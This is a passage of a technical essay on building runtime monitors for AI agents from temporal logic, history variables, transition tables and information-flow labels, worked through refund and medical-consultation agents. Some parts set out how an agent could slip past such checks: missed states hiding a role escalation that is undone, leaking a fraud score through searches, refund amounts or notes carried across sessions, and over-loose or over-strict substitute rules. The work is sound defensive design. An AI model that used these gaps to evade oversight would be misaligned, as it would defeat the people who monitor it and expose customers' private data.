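A designer can avoid much of this construction by writing the rule with operators that refer to the past. Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, describe a method they developed at NASA's Ames Research Center for testing programs. Their algorithm takes a formula about the past and generates the code of a monitor for it. It relies on the fact that the value of each past operator depends only on the present state and on values from one step earlier:

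- `O p`, "once p", is true now if p is true now, or if `O p` was true one step earlier.
- `p S q`, "p since q", is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and `p S q` was true one step earlier.

The formula `p S q` means that q was true at some point and p has been true at every position after that. The operator is useful for an approval that the manager can withdraw. If `signed` marks the arrival of an approval and `withdrawn` marks its withdrawal, then `¬withdrawn S signed` is true while an approval is in force.

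| Position | True propositions | `O signed` | `¬withdrawn S signed` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | false | false |
| 1 | `signed` | true | true |
| 2 | none | true | true |
| 3 | `withdrawn` | true | false |
| 4 | `refund` | true | false |

The refund at position 4 satisfies `G(refund → O signed)` but violates `G(refund → (¬withdrawn S signed))`. The proposition `approved` in the kettle run is a history variable that follows the second of these update rules.

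Havelund and Roşu's monitor stores the present and previous values of every part of the formula. A formula with parts numbered from 0 to m therefore takes 2(m + 1) bits. The withdrawal rule has six parts: the whole condition under the `G`, `refund`, the "since" formula, `¬withdrawn`, `withdrawn` and `signed`. That makes twelve bits. Roşu later reduced the permanent memory to one bit for each past operator, because the monitor can compute everything else from the present state. The withdrawal rule has one such operator, so one bit is enough:

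`in_force := signed or (not withdrawn and in_force)`

If a formula contains one past operator inside another, the monitor has to update the inner one first. The time the monitor takes to process each state is proportional to the length of the formula and does not increase as the trace gets longer.

Roşu also shows that in general no monitor can use substantially less memory. A rule might have k clauses, each allowing a particular event only if a particular fact about the past holds. If the k facts are unrelated, they can be true or false in 2ᵏ combinations. Any of the k events may come next, so the monitor has to distinguish all of these combinations, which takes k bits.

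The two papers differ on how to treat the first position, which has no earlier state. Havelund and Roşu give "previously p" the same value as p there, as if the state had not changed before the monitor started. Roşu's later algorithm makes "previously p" false there. Suppose a shop requires approval one state before any refund, and it attaches the monitor to an agent that is already running. If the first recorded state contains both `refund` and `approved`, the monitor accepts the refund under the earlier convention and reports a violation under the later one. The designer has to choose a convention, and the later one is more cautious for payments.

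Every safety property that LTL can express can be written as `G φ`, where φ refers only to the present and the past. But translating a rule about the future into this form can make it much longer. A monitor for a past formula with k operators needs only k bits of memory, so it has at most about 2ᵏ states. Some future formulas require a number of states that is doubly exponential in their length, so their past equivalents must have exponentially many operators. The past form saves work mainly when the designer thinks of the rule that way from the start, as people usually do when one thing must come before another.

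### Three history variables on one trace

History variables can also hold numbers and sets. The following run tests three rules for the refund agent: the log must be up to date at every even position, every refund needs an earlier approval of the same order, and refunds may total at most 500 euros. The monitor keeps one variable for each rule.

- `even` starts as true and flips at every new position. The invariant is `even → logged`.
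- `approved_orders` starts as the empty set and gains an order whenever the manager approves one. The invariant is that if the last call refunded order o, then o is in the set.
- `total` starts at 0 and grows by the amount of each refund. The invariant is `total ≤ 500`.

In this run, the manager answers each request for approval at once and says yes both times.

| Position | Call just made | `logged` | `even` | `approved_orders` | `total` | Invariants that fail |
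|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, the run starts | true | true | {} | 0 | none |
| 1 | `ask_approval(1182, 300)` | false | false | {1182} | 0 | none |
| 2 | `issue_refund(1182, 300)` | true | true | {1182} | 300 | none |
| 3 | `ask_approval(1184, 150)` | false | false | {1182, 1184} | 300 | none |
| 4 | `issue_refund(1183, 80)` | true | true | {1182, 1184} | 380 | approval |
| 5 | `issue_refund(1184, 150)` | true | false | {1182, 1184} | 530 | total |
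| 6 | `send_email(customer)` | false | true | {1182, 1184} | 530 | log, total |

The log is out of date at positions 1 and 3, which the rule allows. It is up to date at position 5, though the rule does not require it. At position 6 the log is out of date while `even` is true, which violates the rule. Wolper proved that no LTL formula over `logged` alone can express this rule. The LTL formula `G(even → logged)` does not contradict his theorem, because it applies to a trace that also contains `even`.

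The monitor applies the update rule for "once" to each order separately, with one bit per order for whether it has been approved. It stores only the set of orders whose bit is true, so it doesn't need a bit for every order that might ever exist. At position 4 the agent refunds order 1183, which is not in the set. A single `approved` bit for all orders would have let this refund through, because two other orders had been approved.

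At position 5, the variables no longer show the violation on order 1183, because the agent is now refunding order 1184, which has approval. The excess in `total` remains visible because the sum never goes down. This difference doesn't matter if the monitor stops the agent at the first violation. A monitor that writes a report at the end should either check the invariants at every position or keep one more bit that becomes true at the first violation and stays true, like the automaton's error state.

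If an approval covers only one refund, the monitor also has to remove the order from the set when the agent issues the refund. It must check the set as it was before the removal, or every refund would look unapproved.

Sets and sums of this kind cover many of the rules proposed for agents. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) includes a table of requirements and the logics suited to them. In the table's examples, an agent may delete a resource only if it has owned that resource during the session, and may retrieve an order only after authenticating the customer. It may not use a permission after someone has revoked it, and its spending on tool calls must stay within a budget. A monitor can check the first three rules by keeping sets of the resources owned during the session, the authenticated customers and the revoked permissions, and can check the budget with a running sum. The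 table assigns the first three rules to LTL, which is accurate when the lists of resources, customers and permissions are fixed.

Barke and Murali, however, are cautious about relying on states alone. In their example, an agent reorganising a program starts several sub-agents, which change the files in different orders. A condition that should hold at every moment during the work may be hard to find, and they suggest that a log of events can be a better basis for monitoring. History variables partly answer this objection, because a monitor can compute them from such a log. But the designer still has to decide what should be true while the work is half finished. If the only clear requirement concerns the finished program, an invariant can express it only if the invariant is limited to states where the work is done.

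### When the memory or the check becomes too expensive

The set of approved orders has no maximum size. The monitor must keep order 1182 in the set because the agent may refund it at any later step, and the verdict will depend on whether it is there. If n orders could have been approved, there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so any encoding needs at least n bits for some of them. Roşu assigns an infinite monitoring cost to any property that no finite automaton can check, because for any fixed amount of memory there is some run that needs more. In practice, the memory needed may still be small. A million order numbers of eight bytes each take eight megabytes, and if approvals don't carry over to the next run, the shop can delete the set when the run ends.

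The cap of 500 euros is easier because the monitor doesn't need to record how far the agent has exceeded it. In whole cents, it has to distinguish 50,001 permitted totals and one value for "over the limit", which fit in 16 bits. The rule that refunds must never exceed payments received doesn't limit the number of values the monitor has to distinguish.

A designer might delete approvals after 30 days to save memory, but this changes the rule. If an agent refunds an order 31 days after the refund was approved, it satisfies "every refund has an earlier approval", but the monitor would report a violation. If the shop wants approvals to lapse after 30 days, the deletion is correct, and the monitor needs a timestamp for each entry. Deleting old entries from a set of revoked permissions could instead make the monitor miss a violation, when the agent uses a permission that was revoked long ago. Deleting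 an entry leaves the rule unchanged only if the entry can no longer affect any verdict, for example because the payment system permanently refuses refunds for that order.

Some safety properties are hard to check even though they require little memory of the past. Roşu constructs such properties from an arbitrary set S of whole numbers. In a version for the refund agent, the agent may send its first e-mail after exactly k other calls only if k is in S. This is a safety property because a first e-mail after a forbidden number of calls permanently violates the rule. The only history variable the monitor needs is a counter, but it must also determine whether k is in S. If S is the set of code numbers of programs that halt on every input, no monitor can determine this correctly for every k.

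Most safety properties in the mathematical sense have no monitor, because there are as many properties as real numbers but only as many programs as whole numbers. This matters little in practice, since nobody can write most of these properties down either. The choice of notation can cause more practical trouble. Regular expressions describe patterns in sequences of symbols, and a monitor can check an ordinary one efficiently. Roşu shows that if the notation also allows "not" around any part of a pattern, some expressions of length proportional to n³ need monitors whose memory is a tower of n nested powers of two.

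### Monitoring data as well as propositions

*Efficient Checking of Temporal Integrity Constraints Using Bounded History Encoding* (Chomicki, 1995) describes a general form of the approval set for checking rules about a database's past without keeping old copies of the database. For each temporal part of a rule, the system keeps an additional table of the values for which that part is currently true. It computes the new table from the old one and the latest state of the database. For `O approved(o)`, the additional table is exactly `approved_orders`. Its size depends on how many different values have appeared in the database, not on how many updates there have been. A thousand approvals of the same fifty orders leave a table of fifty rows, though the table still grows if new orders keep arriving.

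*Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) also covers rules that compare data from one state to the next. Its example is an agent that is supposed to find the cheapest ticket for a concert. At each step, the marketplace offers a ticket t, and the agent keeps one ticket b bookmarked. If t is for the right concert, and either it is cheaper than the previous bookmark or there was none, then b must now be t. If t is for another concert or costs more, b must stay as it was. When the marketplace offers tickets for the right concert at 100, 110 and 95 euros, the agent should bookmark the first, keep it when the second is offered, and then switch to the third. The monitor needs only the previous value of b and the prices of the two tickets, even though the rule concerns the best offer so far.

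Gianola and colleagues then add the requirement that the agent eventually settle on a particular ticket that costs 100 euros. Once the agent has bookmarked a ticket for 95 euros, it cannot settle on the 100-euro ticket without breaking the first rule, which only allows moves to cheaper tickets. A monitor that checks only the trace so far would not report a violation until the end of the run. To report it immediately, the monitor has to determine that every possible continuation breaks one of the rules. The existing monitors for first-order temporal logic that the paper discusses do not perform this check.

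Looking ahead is impossible in general when rules involve arithmetic. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) extends LTLf with linear arithmetic on values within and across states, and shows that monitoring is undecidable for the full logic but decidable for some classes of rules. In an example from Winkler and colleagues, a number x must increase at every step and must equal 2 at some point. After the values 0 and 3, the rule can no longer be satisfied, because x can only go up. An ordinary automaton misses this because it treats "x has increased" and "x equals 2" as unrelated propositions. A correct monitor has to track which values x can still take, and this calculation may never finish.

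Gianola and colleagues identify classes of rules for which the calculation finishes, including some that combine linear arithmetic with database look-ups, as in the ticket example. Winkler and colleagues find that rewriting the formula step by step is faster than the automaton method on arithmetic rules and can handle more of them, because it considers only the values that occur in the run.

The three history variables for the refund agent avoid the problem. As long as `total` is at most 500, the agent can still comply by issuing no further refunds, so a violation is certain only once `total` exceeds 500. The monitor needs one addition and one comparison for each refund, and no calculation about the future.

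## Rules about which changes of state are allowed

Suppose a manager may lower the role of the agent's account during a run, but nobody may raise it. The roles, numbered from lowest to highest, are viewer (0), clerk (1), manager (2) and administrator (3). An account may start a run in any of them, so no list of forbidden roles can express the rule. The monitor has to compare the role before a step with the role after it:

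`role' ≤ role`

The prime marks the value in the next state. With one proposition per role and the "next" operator, the same rule on finite traces is

`G(viewer → ¬X ¬viewer) ∧ G(clerk → ¬X ¬(viewer ∨ clerk)) ∧ G(manager → ¬X ¬(viewer ∨ clerk ∨ manager))`

A fifth role would add another clause. The rule that total refunds never fall would need 50,000 clauses in this style, one for each total from 0.01 to 500 euros. A designer could shorten the formula by storing the total as sixteen bits and comparing them one by one, but few readers would recognise the rule in the result. The comparison `total' ≥ total` is the same for any range, and to check it the monitor only has to store the previous total as one more history variable.

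The primes come from Lamport's temporal logic of actions (TLA). *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991) defines an action as a true-or-false expression with primed and unprimed variables, so an action in TLA is a kind of change, not a tool call. An expression with only unprimed variables describes a single state. In a note on the journal version, Lamport compares the action `x' = x + 1` with the programming statement `x := x + 1`. The action concerns only x, while the statement may also imply that y stays the same. Similarly, `role' ≤ role` restricts the role and leaves the rest of the state free to change.

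One reason to describe single steps this way is that complex formulas with temporal operators are "easy to get wrong", according to *TLZ Abstract* (2016), which describes a combination of TLA and the specification language Z.

Learn TLA+'s *Action Properties* describes an error that can only be caught by comparing the states before and after a step. A counter should never decrease, but a faulty program moves it from 1 to 0. Both values are legal, and 0 is the starting value, so only the step between them is wrong. The tutorial also warns against requiring `x' = x + 1` at every step, because any step that leaves x unchanged violates the rule. The refund agent's total, for example, doesn't change when the agent sends an e-mail. To restrict only the changes to x, a designer has to write "x' = x + 1, or x is unchanged".

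### Tables, one-way variables and guards

When a variable has a few named values, the designer can list the permitted moves in a table. This one covers the refund for a single order, which starts as `requested`:

| Status now | Status it may change to |
|---|---|
| `requested` | `approved` |
| `approved` | `refunded`, `withdrawn` |
| `withdrawn` | `requested` |
| `refunded` | none |

The status may also stay the same. The table permits four of the twelve possible changes between the four statuses and forbids the rest. After a manager withdraws an approval, the order needs a new request before anyone can approve it again. If the shop later adds a status and forgets to update the table, no order can enter the new status, so the omission blocks legitimate work instead of permitting an unwanted change.

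Database designers have long used tables of allowed state changes. Celko's *State Transition Tables* defines a transition constraint as a rule that an entity can be updated only in certain ways. Such a constraint is often drawn as a diagram with an initial state, the legal next states and one or more final states. Celko points out that the usual SQL declarations, which restrict the values a database may hold, do not cover every business rule. An article on Simple Talk, a website for database developers, describes storing the legal changes in an auxiliary table, using the example of marital status, where "divorced" is a valid value but cannot be the next status of someone who has never married.

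A shop needs the table to apply to every order. "For every order, each step is legal" and "at each step, every order makes a legal move" mean the same thing, but Learn TLA+ notes that TLC, the model checker for TLA+, accepts only the second form. The second form also suits a monitor because it can compare the statuses of all orders each time it records a state.

A one-way variable may move in only one direction, as in `total' ≥ total` for the money refunded so far. The rule can include an exception. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, describes a runtime called Antahkarana, which lets an agent system make its own policy stricter but requires a human to merge any change that makes it looser. In a demonstration, the system lowered the risk score at which it notifies a person from 0.80 to 0.59, and the runtime adopted the change automatically. As a transition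 constraint, the rule for this threshold is

`threshold' ≤ threshold ∨ human_merge`

The runtime uses a fixed ordering of policies to decide whether a change is stricter, regardless of how the proposal describes the change. The drawback is that a policy tightened by mistake stays in force until a person reverses the change.

A guard is a condition that must hold in the old state for a particular action to be allowed. The earlier rule that approval must be in place just before a refund is a guard on `issue_refund`. A guard may also refer to the call's arguments. For example, a guard on `change_role(r)` may require `r` to be no higher than the current role.

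This guard and the comparison `role' ≤ role` can give different results. If an administrator raises the agent's role from a separate console, the agent never calls `change_role`, so the guard has nothing to check. The comparison detects the rise regardless of its cause, but the monitor then reports a violation that the agent did not commit. A shop can use the guard to monitor what the agent does, the comparison to monitor what power its account has, or both.

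### Conditions that every allowed change preserves

Restricting the changes can be enough to keep a run out of the forbidden states. A state condition I holds throughout a run if two things are true:

1. I holds in every permitted first state.
2. Whenever I holds and an allowed change takes place, I still holds afterwards.

I holds at position 0, so by the second point it also holds at position 1, then at position 2, and so on throughout the run. A condition that satisfies both points is called an inductive invariant.

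Liskov and Wing (1994), in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, apply this reasoning to objects in a program. One of their examples is a bag of whole numbers with a fixed maximum size, and the invariant is that the bag never exceeds that size. Every operation that creates a bag must produce one within the limit. The method `put` adds a number, but its guard requires the bag to have room. `get` removes a number, and the other two methods change nothing. Every method therefore preserves the invariant, so nobody has to examine the sequences in which programs might call them.

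A condition can hold in every run without being inductive. Suppose the monitor stores `total`, which starts at 0 euros, and `remaining`, which starts at 500. A refund of `x` euros is allowed only if `x ≤ remaining`, and it adds `x` to `total` and subtracts `x` from `remaining`. The total never exceeds 500, but `total ≤ 500` fails the second test. A state with a total of 480 and 100 remaining satisfies it, and an allowed refund of 60 then brings the total to 540.

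No run can reach that state, but the second test considers every state that satisfies the condition, reachable or not. The designer has to add the missing fact:

`total + remaining = 500 ∧ remaining ≥ 0`

Each refund leaves the sum unchanged, and the guard keeps `remaining` from going below zero. The stronger condition is inductive, and it implies that the total is at most 500. A monitor that blocks every refund without enough money remaining therefore doesn't need a separate check on the total. But the proof covers only refunds that follow these rules. It no longer applies if an accountant pays a customer by hand and updates `total` but not `remaining`. Keeping the check on the total adds one comparison and would detect a total above 500.

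Another method is model checking, the search through every state that a model can reach. Soni did this for an agent that plans and calls tools, modelling its rules about actions, budgets and obligations as a finite transition system. The model has 273 reachable states, and five invariants held in all of them:

- No tool call runs without a capability token, a single-use permission for that particular call.
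- The agent stays within its budget.
- The agent never grants itself permission to write.
- Forgetting a fact also removes whatever the system derived from it.
- The agent honours its obligations instead of dropping them when they conflict.

Soni also built five faulty versions of the model to test the checker. The checker found a violation in each and returned a shortest sequence of steps leading to it. Without such a test, if a bug made the checker miss every violation, its output would look like a successful proof.

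Searching only reachable states avoids the difficulty with `total ≤ 500`, because a search that starts with 0 spent and 500 remaining never reaches 480 spent and 100 remaining. But the result applies only to a model of the size searched. An exhaustive search of a model with three tools and a budget of five units does not rule out a fault that appears with a fourth tool. An inductive proof can cover every size. Soni describes the result as exhaustive within a small scope and leaves inductive proofs to future work.

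The check also covers only the model, not the running program, and it leaves out the learned component that scores an action's risk. For an older part of the runtime, with 291 reachable states, Soni narrows the gap between model and program by replaying traces through the model. The model accepted a million synthetic legal traces and rejected one built by hand to bypass the controls. All these figures come from Soni's own test suite, and Soni acknowledges that this is self-evaluation.

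### What counts as one step

A transition constraint depends on how the monitor divides a run into steps. Suppose the shop limits each refund step to 100 euros:

`total' ≤ total + 100`

An agent that cannot issue one refund of 1,000 euros can still pay out that amount in ten refunds of 100 euros, because the rule allows each step. To limit the whole sum, the shop also needs the cap on the running total.

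Longer steps cause false alarms instead. If the monitor records only every second state, two refunds of 80 euros look like a single rise of 160 euros. A monitor can miss states because, for example, it queries a database only every few seconds. Soni's runtime monitors also sample events rather than observing all of them.

Unrecorded states cause more problems for a table of moves. The following two runs use the order table and a monitor that records positions 0 and 2 but not position 1.

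| Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | What happened | What the monitor finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `requested` | `approved` | `refunded` | two legal moves | an illegal jump from `requested` to `refunded` |
| `approved` | `withdrawn` | `approved` | a legal withdrawal, then an illegal restoration | no change |

The monitor reports the legal run as a violation and accepts the illegal one. The lock example in Learn TLA+ has the same weakness. Only one thread can hold the lock at a time, and the lock must be free before another thread can take it. A monitor that misses the moment when the lock is free will wrongly report that the second thread took it while the first still held it.

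### Constraints across any number of steps

Liskov and Wing had to account for states that a program doesn't observe, because several programs may share an object. In their example, one user stores a stack in a shared directory, and a second user knows it only as a bag. The second user looks at the object occasionally, and the first may change it any number of times between looks. The second user could therefore infer little from a rule about consecutive states when comparing two observations.

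Liskov and Wing's history constraints compare any earlier state with any later one. For a bag, one such constraint is that its maximum size never changes. Another example is a set that has a method to insert numbers but none to delete them, so any number in the set now will stay in it. Their 1999 revision, *Behavioral Subtyping Using Invariants and Constraints*, includes both kinds of rule in the description of a type, with an invariant that applies to a single state and a constraint that relates two.

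To show that a type satisfies its constraint, Liskov and Wing compare the object before and after each method that can change it. Checking these single steps is enough to cover distant states if the relation is transitive, meaning that when it holds from a first state to a second and from the second to a third, it also holds from the first to the third. "At least as large as before" is transitive, but "at most 100 more than before" is not, because two rises of 100 make 200. If a designer wrote the 100-euro limit as a history constraint, it would apply between position 0 and every later position, so the agent could refund only 100 euros in the whole run.

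A transitive constraint cannot cause false alarms when the monitor misses states. If every step from position 0 to position 10 obeys `total' ≥ total`, then the total at position 10 is at least the total at position 0. So if the total falls between two recorded states, at least one step between them broke the rule.

The order table isn't transitive, because it permits `requested` to `approved` and `approved` to `refunded` but not `requested` to `refunded`. The designer could replace it with a table that lists, for each status, the statuses that may come at any later point. A withdrawn order can return to `requested` and repeat the process, so every status may eventually follow `requested`, `approved` or `withdrawn`, but none may follow `refunded`. The new table forbids only the three changes out of `refunded`, compared with eight changes before. It accepts the legal run that caused the false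 alarm, but it would also accept a refund that nobody had approved.

A monitor that compares two recorded values cannot detect a violation that was undone between the recordings. If the agent's role rises from viewer to administrator and returns to viewer before the monitor records it again, `role' ≤ role` still holds between the two recorded states.

One-way variables solve both problems if the system that makes the changes also maintains the variables. For each order, let `requests` and `approvals` count how often the order has entered those statuses. Neither number ever falls, so a later state preserves evidence of what happened between observations. The monitor can then check a condition on whichever states it records:

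`(approved ∨ refunded) → approvals = requests`

The condition holds in the legal run, where position 2 has one request and one approval. It fails after the illegal restoration, where position 2 has one request and two approvals. It would also fail after a refund without approval, which would leave one request and no approvals. Two violations that cancel out in the counts could still go undetected if the monitor misses both. The equivalent for the role is a count of how many times anyone has raised it. The monitor may skip states, but the approval and account systems must make every update.

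### A medical consultation as a state machine

The medical consultation agent in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a table of moves can differ from the temporal formula that is supposed to describe it. The agent, built for traditional Chinese medicine, moves through nine states: INIT, COLLECT, DIAGNOSE, PLAN, PRESCRIBE, REVIEW, FOLLOWUP, COMPLETED and ABORTED. Guards control some of the moves. The agent needs a symptom-completeness score of at least 0.6 to leave COLLECT and a confidence of at least 0.7 to leave DIAGNOSE. The program rejects illegal moves.

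Liu and colleagues call this rejection a "safety invariant" and write that the deployed checks enforce two formulas. In the notation used here, one of them is

`G(prescribe → F(review ∨ aborted))`

One formula in the paper requires every prescription to lead eventually to a review or to an abort that ends the consultation. The paper calls it an invariant, but it is a response requirement, like "every complaint is eventually answered", so no unfinished run violates it.

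The table of moves enforces a different rule, and neither rule implies the other. The paper gives the order as PLAN, PRESCRIBE, REVIEW, and fatal errors lead to ABORTED. If REVIEW and ABORTED are the only exits from PRESCRIBE, the rule is a transition constraint that the state after PRESCRIBE must be PRESCRIBE again, REVIEW or ABORTED.

| States after PLAN | Table of moves | "Prescribe, then eventually review or abort" |
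|---|---|---|
| PRESCRIBE, REVIEW | accepts | satisfied |
| PRESCRIBE, FOLLOWUP, REVIEW | rejects the move to FOLLOWUP | satisfied |
| PRESCRIBE, and the run ends there | accepts | violated, but only once the run has ended |

The table prevents the agent from skipping the review, but it cannot make the review happen. The program also needs a mechanism that forces it to move on, such as the timeout guards that Liu and colleagues mention for preventing stalls. For example, if a guard always moves the consultation from PRESCRIBE to REVIEW or ABORTED within two minutes, the response requirement holds. The designer could then use the deadline as the rule, because a monitor can check it during the run.

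Their other formula is a genuine transition constraint. It requires the agent to stay in COLLECT while completeness is below 0.6, except when a turn limit, a timeout or a similar mechanism forces it onward:

`G((collect ∧ completeness < 0.6 ∧ ¬forced) → X collect)`

Taken literally, the formula forbids an abort during the collection of symptoms. Elsewhere in the paper, fatal errors move the machine into ABORTED, but the list of forced moves does not include them. The formula also uses plain "next", which causes false alarms at the end of the logged runs that Liu and colleagues propose to check, for example when a patient leaves after the first question. Adding ABORTED to the permitted next states would fix the first problem, and replacing `X` with `¬X ¬` would fix the second.

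Liu and colleagues used a suite of 21 unit tests to check the rejection of illegal moves, drug safety and recovery from errors. Their main benchmark of 200 cases ends with the diagnosis, so it doesn't test the step from prescription to review. They think one could in principle check the formulas against every path in the program's transition graph, but leave that to future work.

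## Substitute rules that are stricter or looser than the requirement

The medical agent's table of moves rejects some consultations that its formula accepts, and accepts some that the formula rejects. Such mismatches arise whenever a designer has no exact check for a requirement, or has one but chooses not to store the history that the check needs. Let P be the set of traces that the requirement allows and Q the set that the substitute allows.

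- The substitute is stricter if Q contains only part of P and nothing else. It forbids some acceptable traces.
- It is looser if Q contains all of P and more. It permits some unacceptable traces.
- It errs both ways if each set contains traces that the other lacks.

A monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the requirement. But *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) points out that a stricter rule can have serious drawbacks, and that the extreme case is a rule that forbids every run.

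### Counting what a rule forbids

Suppose the shop forbids the agent from sending outside e-mail after reading a private file. Schneider uses the same rule, "No Send after FileRead", as his first example of a security automaton. To enforce it, a monitor needs one bit that records whether a read has happened.

If each call in a run of four is a private-file read (R), an outside e-mail (E) or something else (O), there are 3⁴ = 81 possible sequences. The rule forbids any E after an R. If the agent never reads a file, each call is E or O, which gives 2⁴ = 16 acceptable sequences. If the first read is at call k, the k − 1 calls before it are E or O, and the 4 − k calls after it must be R or O. That gives 2³ = 8 acceptable sequences for each of the four values of k, or 32 in all. The rule therefore allows 16 + 32 = 48 sequences and forbids the other 33.

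A simpler rule forbids any session that contains both a read and an e-mail, in any order. It allows the 16 sequences without a read and the 16 without an e-mail. OOOO belongs to both groups, so the total is 31. The rule forbids the other 50 sequences, 17 more than necessary. In those 17, such as EORO, every e-mail comes before the first read.

The table compares these rules with three others, taking "no e-mail after a read" as the requirement.

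| Rule | Sequences forbidden | Acceptable but forbidden | Unacceptable but permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No e-mail after a read | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Never both in one session | 50 | 17 | 0 |
| No e-mails at all | 65 | 32 | 0 |
| No e-mail directly after a read | 26 | 0 | 7 |
| No e-mail directly before or after a read | 40 | 12 | 5 |

The last rule is too loose in some cases and too strict in others. It permits ROEO, where the agent reads a file and sends an e-mail two calls later, but forbids EROO, where the e-mail came first. Yet it forbids 40 sequences, which is closer to the requirement's 33 than the 50 that "never both" forbids. The number of forbidden sequences alone is therefore a poor guide to how good a substitute is.

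The advantage of "never both" is that the shop can enforce it without a monitor, by giving each session either the file tool or the e-mail tool. Using a monitor for this rule doesn't save any memory, because the monitor has to distinguish three situations: no read or e-mail so far, a read, and an e-mail.

The count gives every sequence the same weight, but an agent doesn't choose its calls at random, and forbidding a sequence that never occurs stops no work. A shop would learn more by running a proposed rule on recorded traces and counting how many ordinary jobs it would have stopped. For the refund agent, that might be nearly all of them. In the kettle run, the agent reads the customer's complaint at position 3 and writes to the customer at position 5, which even the requirement in the first row forbids.

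### A flag in place of secrecy

The shop wants e-mails to reveal nothing private, so it doesn't object to that e-mail. The rule "no e-mail after a read" is already a substitute for this requirement. Secrecy depends on comparing runs, so it can't be defined as a set of acceptable traces, and we have to compare systems instead. A rule is stricter than secrecy if every system whose runs all obey the rule keeps the secret. According to Schneider, monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a rule that implies the absence of such flow but isn't equivalent to it.

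If secrecy concerns only the text of e-mails within one session, the flag enforces it, because an e-mail written before the first read cannot depend on the file's contents. But the flag also stops a lot of harmless mail, including the reply about the kettle.

If secrecy covers everything an outsider can observe, the flag also misses leaks. After reading the fraud score, the agent can include it in a web search or choose a refund amount that reveals it. It can also save the score in a note and e-mail it in a later session, after the flag has been cleared. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some hard to find, and that the definition of `Send` has to include them all.

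Information-flow control replaces the single flag with a label on each piece of data that records where the data came from or who may receive it. Anything derived from the data inherits the label, and the monitor checks the labels when data leave the system. The shop could then let a customer receive text based on their own letter but not text based on their fraud score.

It is hard to tell which inputs influenced a language model's output. If the model has read five files, any of them may have influenced its next e-mail, so a cautious monitor attaches all five files' labels to the e-mail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how this leads to every piece of data having every label, at which point tracking labels no longer serves a purpose. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that cautious labelling can make agents unusable unless there are safe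 rules for removing labels. A system can limit the problem by keeping data in variables that the model can pass to a tool without reading their contents.

A label tracker can be both too strict and too loose. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares its own tracker, NeuroTaint, with FIDES, a monitor that labels variables and can hide their contents from the model. FIDES wrongly flagged 94 of 140 control cases, in which the tracked data did not reach the sensitive action. It also missed 23 of 40 cases in which the data had an influence only through the agent's choice of what to do. NeuroTaint made one error among the 140 and three among the 40. In a separate set of 14 controls, where several sources covered overlapping topics, NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 and FIDES flagged nine. These figures are a poor guide to which tracker would better protect a shop's private files, because NeuroTaint's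 developers ran the comparison and FIDES was built to stop malicious instructions hidden in tool results.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) combines cautious tracking with a language model that checks the content. The tracker lists every record that may have influenced a message, and the checker compares the message with those records. The checker can therefore look for paraphrases, selective omissions and coded references, which a filter that reads only the outgoing text could easily miss. The tracker may be too strict, because its list may include records that had no influence on the message. The checker can be too strict or too loose.

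### A deadline in place of "eventually"

The requirement that every complaint eventually gets an answer is a set of traces, but a monitor cannot decide it during the run. A designer might first look for a looser rule that a monitor can enforce. The tightest such rule is the safety part, which Alpern and Schneider separate from any requirement. Mastroeni and Giacobazzi (2010), in *An Abstract Interpretation-based Model for Safety Semantics*, give the example of all traces in which a repeats a finite number of times and c then repeats forever. The tightest looser safety rule adds only the trace in which a repeats forever.

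If `a` means the agent is working and `c` means it has stopped, the requirement is that the agent eventually stops for good. The looser rule still forbids the agent from starting again after it stops, which is useful, but allows it to work forever. The looser rule forbids nothing for the complaint requirement, as for `F mailed`.

The designer therefore has to choose a stricter rule, such as requiring an answer within k steps. No choice of k is best. Alur and Henzinger's *Finitary Fairness* (1998) studies the same problem for two processes that share a processor. A schedule is fair if both processes keep getting turns, and k-bounded if neither gets more than k turns in a row. Every k excludes some fair schedules, and k + 1 excludes fewer. The requirement that some bound exists is also a liveness property, so a monitor cannot enforce it either. It also excludes fair schedules in which the waits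 keep growing, to one turn, then two, then three, and so on.

Every finished agent run has a longest wait, so on finished runs "eventually" and "within some bound" mean the same thing. But the monitor must use a specific bound k, and it will count an answer at step k + 1 as a violation even though that answer satisfies "eventually".

*ProbGuard* defines a deadline counter for rules of this kind. The counter is idle until a trigger, such as a complaint, arrives without a response. It then starts at K and goes down by one at each step. A response makes it idle again. If the counter reaches zero and the next step has no response, it enters a violation state that it never leaves. The deadline becomes the state invariant "the counter is not in the violation state".

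Taken literally, this definition allows one step too many. Suppose K is 2 and a complaint arrives at position 4. The counter is 2 at position 4, 1 at position 5 and 0 at position 6. An answer at position 7 still sets the counter to idle, although the formula requires an answer by position 6. Starting the counter at K − 1 would fix this. The extra step hardly matters with a limit of 100 steps, but it matters more for one of ProbGuard's traffic rules, which gives a car two steps to stop at a red light.

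One counter is enough when a single response meets every open obligation, as when a car stops. A shop needs a separate counter for each complaint, because with a shared counter, an answer about order 1182 would also clear the complaint about order 1183.

The substitute rule can be too loose at the end of a run. If a complaint arrives just before the agent finishes, the run ends while the counter is still above zero, so the monitor reports nothing even though the customer gets no answer. The shop can forbid the closing call `done` while any counter is running. An agent that crashes never makes that call, so the shop also needs to check for open complaints after the run.

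Whether a monitor can enforce a deadline also depends on the deadline's unit. Schneider discusses a rule that no user may wait longer than a fixed time for a resource. A monitor that can only halt the program can enforce this limit if it is measured in execution steps but not if it is measured in seconds, because halting the program stops the steps but not the clock. Even with a limit in steps, halting the shop's agent would satisfy the rule but leave the customer waiting. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), study monitors that can also insert actions of their own. Such a monitor could pass the complaint to a member of staff shortly before the deadline.

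A limit in steps also depends on what counts as a step. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009), in *Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games*, name two strengths of "eventually": it doesn't depend on how finely a run is divided into steps, and nobody has to work out a time bound. A deadline has neither strength. If a new version of the agent makes five small calls where the old one made one, a limit of 20 calls becomes much tighter without anyone changing it. Hours are a more sensible unit for customer complaints, although the monitor then has to do more than stop the agent.

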